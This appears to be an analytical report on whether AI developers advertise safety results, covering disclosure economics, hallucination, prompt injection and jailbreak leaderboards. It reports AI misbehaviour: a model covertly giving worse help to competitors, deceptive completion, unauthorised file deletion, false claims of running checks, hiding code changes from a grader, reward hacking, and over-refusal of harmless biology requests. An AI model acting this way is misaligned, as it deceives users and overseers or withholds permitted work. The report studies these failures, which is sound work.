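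Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) recreated Akerlof's market with AI systems in *When Life Gives You AI*. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about possible skin cancers, loan applications and hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, the lemons, 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label that was true but incomplete, because a third of the lemons also had a high score.

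The labels helped people choose when six of the ten systems were lemons. A high score then meant a two-in-three chance of a good system, and participants with labels earned significantly more. With nine lemons, a high score meant only a one-in-four chance, and the gain in earnings was not statistically significant. A good score does little to help the seller of a good product if many weak products can also show one.

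The labels did not lead people to use AI more often. Even participants who could identify a good system with certainty handed only 58% of their decisions to AI. A developer that pays for honest disclosure might therefore win customers mainly from its rivals rather than from people new to AI. The experiment probably overstates the benefit of disclosure, since participants knew that the labels were true and found out at once whether each decision was correct.

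### Harm to people who are not customers

Customers have a reason to pay for protection against harm to themselves. In an experiment on personalised AI, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found that people would pay for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. On average, those who used the AI service offered more than the protection was worth to them in money. However, the label removed all doubt about leaks, which few real certificates can do.

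Many of the results in a system card concern harm to people other than the buyer. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer, but most of the model's buyers lose nothing. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that outsiders bear the risks of AI systems but have little ability to scrutinise them. In the five-developer example, if buyers bear only a quarter of the harm and ignore the rest, the best developer's gain from publishing falls from 4 units to 1, just as it does when only a quarter of buyers care.

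Safety results differ in how much they benefit the customer. A company whose AI agent falls for a prompt injection may lose its own money or its clients' records, so it has reason to value resistance to those attacks. Resistance to jailbreaks mostly protects other people, though a business that puts a chatbot on its website may also fear embarrassment. Refusing to help with biological weapons protects almost everyone, but each customer receives only a tiny share of the benefit. Some customers do care about protecting strangers, and if many were willing to pay for it, developers would have more reason to advertise these results.

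The law could make developers pay for harm to outsiders, which would give them a reason to make their models safer whatever their customers wanted. This incentive is limited because a court cannot collect more than a company has. *Three Ceilings* cites research from the 1980s on companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Such a company would pay for only part of the damage, and even the richest developers could not pay for a pandemic.

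### Safeguards that get in the customer's way

Safeguards can also make a product worse for customers. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared several ways of protecting models from jailbreaks and found that the most cautious methods often refused harmless requests. These included a filter that blocks unusual-looking text and a method in which the model checks its own answer. Rewording each request before the model answers caused the fewest unnecessary refusals but gave weaker protection. A second check also takes more computing and usually more time.

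Customers notice refusals immediately, but they can't see the harmful answers a model has withheld from other people. *I used to love Claude* (Grush, 2026) complains that the newer Claude models increasingly misread harmless questions as attempts at something sinister. This is one reviewer's impression, not a measurement, and refusals were only part of the complaint, since Grush was already considering a move to Google's Gemini because it was better value.

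Developers have sometimes presented looser safeguards as an improvement. *Ethical AI as a Market Differentiator*, by the consultancy The Decision Lab, describes an announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT would drop some of its restrictions for adults, allowing it to act more like a friend and to write erotica. The Decision Lab takes this as a sign that many executives expect weaker safeguards to be good for business. It argues that they are wrong and that safety can attract customers, but the announcement suggests that OpenAI thought some of its users wanted fewer restrictions.

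Customers disagree about how cautious a model should be, unlike the buyers in Grossman's market, who all prefer more apples. This disagreement may itself encourage developers to stay silent. A high refusal rate on risky requests could reassure a school but annoy a novelist or a security researcher. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains that a company may prefer to say nothing when it is unsure what its audience wants, because any figure could displease somebody. The argument comes from the theory of financial disclosure and applies best to results that involve a trade-off. It does not explain why developers are silent about reward hacking, since hardly any customer wants a model that does it.

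### What a failure rate tells customers

Advertising even an excellent safety result reminds customers that the product sometimes fails. A developer that advertises a 2% failure rate may do worse than a competitor that doesn't mention failures. Several recent experiments have tested how people respond to warnings about AI, but none compares a developer that publishes its failure rate with one that does not.

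*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. All the participants used the same model, but some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning reduced their trust and made them less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. The effect on willingness to return was small, at 0.15 standard deviations. In a random pair of people, one from each group, the person who saw the warning would be less willing to return about 54% of the time. A banner that said only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect.

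More detailed warnings can have a larger effect. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of using AI for health information. The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, which makes the equivalent figure about 62%. The drop was larger among people who knew less about AI, who tended to trust it more at the start. But participants had to read each card and rate its importance, so they paid far more attention than most people would give to one row in a launch table. The cards also described the risks of AI models in general, so the experiment cannot show whether a developer that published such a warning would reduce trust only in itself or in all developers.

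Other results are less discouraging for a developer. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested real-time warnings about the risks of chatbots. Participants came to see the answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots barely changed. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, some people trusted the system more because they took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes conflicting findings on whether certificates raise trust in AI, and raises the possibility that certificates change investors' behaviour without changing the trust they report.

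These warnings contained only bad news. A comparison such as "2% for our model, 9% for theirs" also contains good news, and could work differently. An experiment with two otherwise identical models, one with a published failure rate and one without, would test the idea directly. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a similar study in which about 5,000 Americans would choose between imaginary AI assistants. The plan lists the type of provider, performance, access and price as features, but does not mention safety.

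### Critics, courts and rivals

Critics as well as customers read safety disclosures, so a candid developer can draw criticism that a less candid one with the same policy would avoid. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that the model had safeguards against requests for help in building competing AI models. Instead of refusing, the model would give less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic said the safeguards affected only 0.03% of developers, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quoted the disclosure and called the policy a risk to any business that relied on Claude. Ready, who trains small models for a travel website, could no longer tell whether a bad answer was a mistake or a hidden restriction.

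Critics can also dismiss a disclosure as advertising. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic warned that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that Altman later called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

Ding uses a mathematical model to examine another drawback of disclosure. A public warning about a dangerous ability helps others prepare, but it is also a sign to a rival that the developer is ahead. The rival may then speed up its own research, which does the most damage to a developer with a valuable lead. In the model, advanced developers therefore withhold such findings more often than less advanced ones.

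As an invented example, suppose that 60% of the developers with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that the rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the developer is advanced. A developer gains 2 units from publishing a warning but uses up between 0 and 5 units preparing it, with every amount equally likely. If the rival speeds up, an advanced developer loses 2 units and a less advanced one loses 1. Ding's formula then gives a 50% chance that the rival speeds up after a warning. An advanced developer therefore expects to lose 1 of the 2 units it gains, so it publishes only if preparation uses less than 1 unit, which happens 20% of the time. A less advanced developer expects to lose only half a unit, so it publishes if preparation uses less than 1.5 units, which happens 30% of the time. Warnings are then equally likely to come from either kind of developer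 (60% × 20% = 40% × 30%), so the rival sees a 50% chance that the developer is advanced and has no reason to prefer speeding up or holding back.

This part of the case rests on theory. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the Mythos warning changed OpenAI's schedule. The theory also concerns dangerous abilities, and a rival would learn much less about who was ahead from a low jailbreak rate.

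If a model harmed somebody, a lawyer could also use the developer's published failure rate to show that the company had known about the problem. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risk unless the law protects those that disclose it. Jin and colleagues mention a similar theory that fear of lawsuits over health risks can discourage drug companies from publishing good news as well as bad. This fear better explains why a developer would publish no system card than why it would leave safety results out of a launch table, since a lawyer can quote a system card as easily as a launch post. However, a prominent claim might make it easier to argue that customers had relied on it.

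Developers do publish long system cards despite these risks, perhaps mainly for reasons other than attracting customers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which covers models that developers use inside their own companies, points out that laws in California and New York and a European code of practice require some disclosure, and that disclosure can also reassure policymakers, board members and a developer's own safety staff. These readers will look for a safety result in a long document, so the developer has little need to put it in the launch table for them.

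### Do buyers assume that models are already safe?

A simpler explanation is that customers may already assume the large developers are safe enough, so a developer that raised the subject might only unsettle them. Airlines rarely advertise their crash records because passengers make the same assumption about any airline they can book. Suppose buyers expect a 3% failure rate from any of the five developers that does not publish its rate. The developer with a 2% rate would gain only 1 unit by publishing it, and the other four would each lose between 1 and 7 units by publishing theirs.

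Legal protection could make this assumption reasonable. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports simulations in which AI models played customers and experts, such as mechanics, whose work the customers could not judge. When a rule required the experts to solve the customer's problem, every customer was willing to hire one, even though most types of expert overcharged. Customers who can count on a remedy need less evidence in advance. But a remedy for the customer does not help other people harmed by the product.

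The comparison with airlines is also weak in that regulators enforce minimum standards for aircraft, while most AI developers' safety rules are voluntary. Leading models can also differ considerably in behavior, as they did in OpenAI's computer-use test, so customers may be wrong to assume they are all equally well behaved.

F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, found that 84% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots but still used them every week. About 90% felt responsible for checking the answers, although more than a third of users rarely or never checked an answer that sounded confident. F-Secure sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting that people are worried. Even so, 51% of non-users said that a strong security guarantee would not persuade them to start. Most of these users seem to have noticed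 the risks and decided that chatbots were useful enough to keep using, which gives developers little reason to compete for them on safety. Businesses that let a model handle their clients' records have more to lose and may be harder to satisfy.

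## Which safety results do help to sell a model?

A safety result should be easiest to sell when the customer would bear the cost of the failure. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an investment research note, estimates what failures at work cost. A wrong answer costs almost nothing in drafting or internal search, but it can cost hundreds of dollars if it reaches a customer or a regulator. PitchBook assumes $17 per failed attempt, about ten minutes of an employee's time. On that assumption, a completed task costs about $2.56 with Anthropic's Opus if it succeeds nine times in ten, and about $5.83 with Meta's Muse Spark if it succeeds three times in four.

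The totals include the cost of failed attempts. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each failure costs the customer F, the expected cost of a finished task is (c + (1 − p)F) / p. PitchBook's totals imply that an attempt costs about 60 cents with Opus and 12 cents with Muse Spark. Muse Spark is therefore cheaper unless a failure costs the customer more than about $2.30. These failures mostly come from limited ability, but the same reasoning applies when a model invents a fact, leaks a file or misreports its work.

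### Hallucination

OpenAI made accuracy a selling point when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. With web search on, the reasoning model gave 78% fewer answers containing a major factual error than its predecessor, o3. OpenAI rounded this to about 80% in the launch post. An AI grader checked the answers, and OpenAI reported in the system card that human checkers agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own earlier models.

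The same card has a less flattering result on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without web access, GPT-5's reasoning model answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. By Artificial Analysis's definition, GPT-5 guessed on 89% of the questions it could not answer correctly (40 out of 45), and o3 guessed on all of them. The improvement in the launch post was real, but it depended partly on web access.

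Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most tests reward right answers without penalising wrong ones, which gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question. It designed its own test to discourage guessing. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, even though the model did very well on tests of ability. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, have the lowest rates in Artificial Analysis's ranking, at 4% each.

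A low rate alone does not make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions, ranks third in that ranking at 8%. If a model knows 75 answers out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 15 wrong answers. A second model that knows 55 and guesses on 4% of the rest gives about two wrong answers, but it leaves 43 questions unanswered. A pharmacist might still prefer the second model because it makes fewer errors, though a novelist might prefer the first.

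Hallucination also has little effect on the overall ranking. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave avoiding hallucination a weight of 5% in version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Argon, with a hallucination rate of 4%, scored 50, eight points behind the leader at the time, Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra later came second with about 62, despite a hallucination rate of 59%. If the index simply subtracts the hallucination rate from 100, cutting Astra's rate to 4% would add about 2.8 points (5% of 55), provided that it lost no correct answers by guessing less. Astra would then be almost level with the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65.

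Artificial Analysis mentioned GPT-6 Astra's 59% hallucination rate in a chart caption, along with 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and left both out of its key takeaways. In September, it had given more prominence to a better result, a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm revised its questions in October, so the 51% and the 59% are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra include two of the firm's other indexes but not its hallucination rate. OpenAI may not have had the figure in time, or may have seen little advantage in advertising a model that still guessed half the time.

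There is no good evidence that either Astra's 59% or Argon's 4% affected adoption. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) tracks which AI developers American businesses pay, using records from the corporate card company Ramp. OpenAI's share stayed at 40.6% in October, the month after it launched GPT-6 Astra with a much lower hallucination rate. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gained most, rising 2.2 points to 6.3%, which Kharazian attributes to its coding product and a popular agent. But the October figures are too early to show any effect of GPT-6.2, and they don't separate payments to a company by model. The comparison also leaves out Google, so it provides no evidence about Argon.

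### Prompt injection

Developers have been more willing to compare themselves with rivals on prompt injection. Anthropic's November 2025 launch post for Claude Opus 4.5 included a chart of attack success rates. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, compared with 12.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Anthropic said Opus 4.5 was harder to trick than any other leading model. With ten attempts, however, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose to 33.6%.

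Anthropic (2026) publishes newer figures in its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards. One benchmark comes from the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. The rate was 1.0% for the larger Opus 5.5.

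The average for Haiku 5.5 hides a large difference between kinds of work. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time in coding and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic recommends Haiku for browser use, among other things, so some customers should pay more attention to the 24.4%. Anthropic did not test three of the Chinese models in the accompanying chart, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on screen-based tasks. If those models have the same weakness as Haiku, the chart makes them look safer than they are.

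OpenAI has not included a similar comparison in its main tables. The tables for GPT-6 Astra, published ten months after the Opus 4.5 launch, have no row for prompt injection. The only alignment row in which OpenAI scored Claude models was its test of misbehaviour during computer use. Many of the failures in that test, like successful prompt injections, would harm the customer.

### Data privacy

Data privacy is easier to advertise because a developer can promise it in a contract. In the GPT-6 Astra post, OpenAI offered "Zero Data Retention" to eligible customers of its API, the service that companies use to build a model into their own products. Customers can understand a retention period of zero without interpreting a benchmark.

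Three months earlier, Anthropic had done the opposite when it launched Claude Fable 5. It announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services, to detect misuse such as new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train on the data, to log every time staff looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

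OpenAI did not mention this policy in its post, but a bank or a law firm choosing between the two would easily notice the difference. Anthropic was asking customers to accept less privacy to protect other people from attackers. OpenAI said it was testing a way to monitor for misuse while preserving customers' privacy. If that works, the conflict between customers' privacy and other people's safety may become less important.

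### Honest reporting by agents

A customer who delegates work to an AI agent needs to know what the agent did. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. When researchers removed the images from a set of questions about charts, the older o3 answered as if it could see them 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI also used this comparison in its launch post. In coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome, deceptive answers fell from 47% to 17%.

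OpenAI again advertised honesty with GPT-6 Astra, saying that the model was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own abilities. The launch table gives 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, with no scores for Claude or Gemini. The result measures false claims about what the model can do, not how often it gets facts wrong, although the row is labelled as a hallucination benchmark.

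Anthropic has published its own honesty results, also without rivals' scores. It ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another model look for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery and false claims to have finished work. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of them. In another test, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 records in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automated grader and asked it to summarise the work. It mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time.

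A customer cannot tell whether Anthropic's 96.2% is better or worse than OpenAI's 4.2%, because the tests measure different things. It would help if both companies used the same public test, such as MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure will state something it believes to be false. Anthropic ran MASK and reported that Sonnet 5.5 did worse on it than Sonnet 5. OpenAI could run it too, and either company could publish the other's score.

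### Protection of children

Parents have strong reasons to want a safe chatbot, but developers have mostly offered them parental controls and age limits rather than measured failure rates. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. The controls let parents restrict hours of use and receive alerts about signs of acute distress. In October 2025, the chatbot company Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

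OpenAI does measure some failures of this kind. The GPT-5 system card includes a test of requests for sexual content involving minors. The faster of the two main GPT-5 models did slightly worse than GPT-4o, a difference OpenAI attributed to chance. A company is unlikely to advertise such a test, because parents would find any failure rate above zero alarming. Parents also can't check a failure rate themselves, as they can check that a time limit works.

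### Why businesses chose Anthropic

A reputation for safety may help to sell a model more than any single safety result does, because customers can rely on it without reading the tests. VentureBeat argues that Anthropic's safety work makes Claude more predictable, and that businesses choose Claude for that reason. A director of engineering at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks said Anthropic cared more about safety and security than other developers did and discussed security in every meeting. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, praised Claude for limiting "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors".

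These customers did give safety as a reason, but they are a small and favourable selection. Palo Alto Networks reported developing new features 20–30% faster with Claude, which might have been enough to justify the purchase. VentureBeat also relies on estimates by Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models and OpenAI 27%, but those shares don't show why businesses chose Claude.

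Of the surveys that have asked about the reasons, a 2024 one by Menlo, quoted by Willison (2024), is the most favourable to safety. Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) described spending as concentrating on a few high-performing models, and TechBriefly (2025) reported the market shares from its survey. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, reported its own survey in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026).

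| Source | Sample | Kind of evidence | Result | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2024 | 600 IT decision-makers | Stated reasons for changing model | Security and safety 46%, price 44%, performance 42%, expanded capabilities 41% | Investor in Anthropic |
| Tully and colleagues, July 2025 | Over 150 technical leaders | Reported use | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% | Investor in Anthropic |
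| Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026 | 100 executives at large companies | Reported use and reasons | OpenAI 78%, Anthropic 44%; capability gains drove Anthropic's growth | Investor in OpenAI |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | US businesses that use Ramp | Payments | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% | Sells payment services |

The 46% in the 2024 survey is weaker evidence than it looks. With 600 respondents, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so safety may not really have ranked above price or performance. The answer also combined safety with security, so many respondents may have been thinking about confidential data. In the same report, Menlo said some companies had moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the new model became the state of the art.

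The Andreessen Horowitz survey points more clearly to capability. Executives who used Anthropic for software development and data analysis consistently cited its rapid improvement, and 75% of its customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its newest models. Trust mattered in other choices. Executives preferred closed models to open ones partly for data security, and 65% preferred established software suppliers where possible, partly because they trusted them. This kind of trust helps large companies compete with newcomers, but it does not explain a choice between Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors with opposite interests also agree that the market rewards performance.

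Payment records show what businesses bought, regardless of what they said in surveys. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic took the lead in April 2026, when 34.4% of businesses paid for its products and 32.3% paid for OpenAI's. Ramp warned that Anthropic could lose customers because of high costs, outages and declining quality, but did not mention safety. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reported July index figures of 42.4% for Anthropic and 39.5% for OpenAI. Anthropic's share continued to rise even though a government directive forced the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5 temporarily, so doubts about that model's safety do not seem to have driven many businesses away.

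### Claude Fable 5 and safety as permission to sell

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 as a model it had "made safe for general use". The phrase was in the first sentence of the post, next to the claim that the model belonged to the same class as Mythos. Few developers have given safety such prominence in a launch. Anthropic was mainly explaining why it could now sell abilities it had previously considered too dangerous to release widely, rather than claiming that Fable was safer than its rivals.

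The post gave several figures to support the claim:

- An external programme that paid people to find weaknesses had run for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any forbidden request. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.
- An unnamed outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The tester called its safeguards the most robust of any it had tried, but the only other models Anthropic named were its own.
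- Safeguards redirected requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The last figure would have reassured customers who worried that the safeguards would make the product worse. But it is an average. Anthropic redirected most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have lost much more than an accountant. When it restored access after the withdrawal, Anthropic explained that it had deliberately blocked some requests that were probably harmless, with a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. The safeguards therefore made the model less useful for some work, although customers could not have bought it without them.

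News coverage included both the safety and the capability claims. Axios explained how the safeguards would stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure, and repeated Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 beat OpenAI's and Google's models on every benchmark.

### Was the restricted release of Mythos Preview caution or publicity?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. The company said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards.

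There is good evidence that this was caution. A limited release gave defenders time to repair the vulnerabilities the model had found. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, then released Fable 5 with new safeguards, as it had said it hoped to do. OpenAI later adopted a similar arrangement. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks, and OpenAI planned looser safeguards for defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

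The release was also excellent publicity. A model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell sounds more impressive than one that leads a benchmark by two points, and people who never read benchmark tables understand the claim. Sam Altman is a competitor, but he had a point about the effect when he called the release "fear-based marketing." By June, Anthropic could introduce Fable 5 as "Mythos-class" and expect readers to know what that meant. Glasswing was also a commercial product, priced at more than twice what Anthropic later charged per token for Fable 5.

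Limited computing power may have been another reason. Ramp reported frequent outages and usage limits at Anthropic that spring, and a general release of a large new model would have strained its capacity further. Anthropic also released Fable 5 to subscribers in stages because it expected very high demand.

Anthropic could have been sincerely cautious and still benefited from the attention. Its share of businesses on Ramp rose by 3.8 percentage points in April, the month of the announcement, after averaging gains of about two points a month over the previous year. That is consistent with a publicity effect, but most of those businesses could not buy Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's share was already growing quickly.

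### What would customers pay for a safer model?

None of these surveys asked businesses how much more they would pay for a model with a lower failure rate. A choice experiment could estimate this. Researchers show people pairs of imaginary products with different features and prices, then work out how much people will pay for each feature. If people were equally likely to choose an assistant with a 4% failure rate at $15 a month and one with a 2% rate at $20, the lower rate would be worth $5 a month to them.

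The experiment that Lee and Yang registered would apply this method to AI assistants and let participants choose no assistant. If it also included a failure rate, it could show whether a safer model attracts new users or only takes them from competitors. The answers would still be stated preferences, since participants don't have to pay a monthly bill.

Anthropic has come close to running the test with real purchases. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards, but Anthropic charged the same for both and decided who could buy Mythos 5. If any customer could have chosen between them at different prices, the sales would have shown how much customers would pay for the safeguards, or to avoid them.

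## What do independent safety leaderboards measure, and do developers use them?

Customers can compare the safety of two models only if someone has run the same test on both. Developers rarely do this, so outside organisations have tried to. Stanford University published an early safety leaderboard in 2024, and a non-profit and three companies published five more between July and December 2026. Some leaderboards test whether a model will help an attacker, while others test how it behaves towards its own user. A developer can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

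### HELM Safety

When Stanford launched HELM Safety in November 2024, people could rarely find results for two models on the same safety test. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues checked which results already existed for 24 well-known models on five public benchmarks. Of the 120 possible combinations, 17 had a full and current result. Thirteen of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, had no result on any of the five. The researchers then ran all the missing tests. The benchmarks covered violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The smallest had 100 plainly unsafe requests, and the largest had more than 58,000 questions about social bias.

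The leaderboard later grew to 81 models, but two of its five benchmarks stopped being informative. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* marks one as saturated, and its *SimpleSafetyTests* marks the other. The original HarmBench used 16 attack methods to disguise its harmful requests. HELM Safety sent the requests undisguised, which is cheaper and easier to repeat, but also much easier for a model to pass. The 2026 leaderboards mostly use harder tests.

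### FAR.AI's price for breaking a model

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on July 29, 2026. It ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They generated 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known building blocks, and an experienced specialist put together 500 more. To save money, they tried each jailbreak on eight requests per area, then on 24, and used the full set only for jailbreaks that had worked at least half the time.

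| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among the specialist's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The difference between the top two and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood everything, so the difference was not confined to the newest models.

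The zeros don't rule out successful attacks. If three in every 1,000 random jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which they describe as more expensive but particularly effective against the most robust models. They did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost.

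An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged the answers. Compared with human labels on 600 attempts, it wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. In biology it missed about a third. If those misses were spread evenly, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% in biology and would never count as universal. The misses must be somewhat uneven, because FAR.AI found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3. FAR.AI found none among the specialist's attacks on Grok 4.5. This suggests, though not strongly, that the developer, SpaceXAI, made improvements, since the judge misses so many real successes. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

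FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less careful than the full report. According to the announcement, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area tested. In the report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and jailbreaks found by random search tended to work in only one. The ranking would be the same either way, but far more people will read the announcement than the report.

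### Arena's record of agents at work

Arena's Alignment Index, launched on October 8, 2026, measures how AI agents behave when users give them real work, without any attacks. Arena examined 90,000 such sessions across 27 models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists three kinds of failure that count against a model: acting without authorisation, attributing something to the wrong source, and "deceptive completion", which means falsely claiming to have finished a task. Arena's summary of the results said that alignment was improving from one generation of models to the next, but that even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks that they had not.

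These failures mostly hurt the customer, so this ranking should be easier to use in marketing than one about weapons. Real sessions also contain fewer signs of a test that a model could detect. However, 90,000 sessions is only about 3,300 per model on average, so a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions would not appear for most models.

Arena listed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top of the same ranking, with Opus 5.5 sixth and a Claude Fable model ninth. Both accounts can be true, but all three developers could quote Arena's wording, while a reader of the news story would conclude that OpenAI had won.

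The order differed from Arena's capability rankings. Six weeks later, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) by 107 points, and GPT-6.1 Sol was thirteenth.

### Artificial Analysis's single score

Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index that developers and journalists quote. On December 1, 2026, it added a Safety Index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), that covers 56 models. The firm adapted four public tests and wrote a fifth to check whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common jailbreaks. A model gains points for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals.

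The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as child sexual exploitation and weapons capable of mass killing. This avoids most arguments about what a model should refuse. Artificial Analysis plans to add leaks of personal data, malicious use of tools and flattery later. A business choosing a model for its own staff would probably care more about those than about weapons.

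Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters the developer has added. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters. It reasons, correctly, that a determined attacker could do the same. But a hospital that rents an open-weight model from a cloud provider with good filters gets a safer product than the one Artificial Analysis tested. Part of a closed model's lead over an open one may come from filters, which this hospital would have with either model.

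### Gray Swan's separate results

The security company Gray Swan gives no overall score. By early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks, with a separate failure rate for each. The subjects include chemical and biological misuse, prompt injection, reward hacking, flattery and manipulative design. Three of the newest reports show the same three results:

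| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The misuse figures give the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. The reward hacking figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The three models rank in the same order on all three tests. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon, so a customer who chose by brand could be misled.

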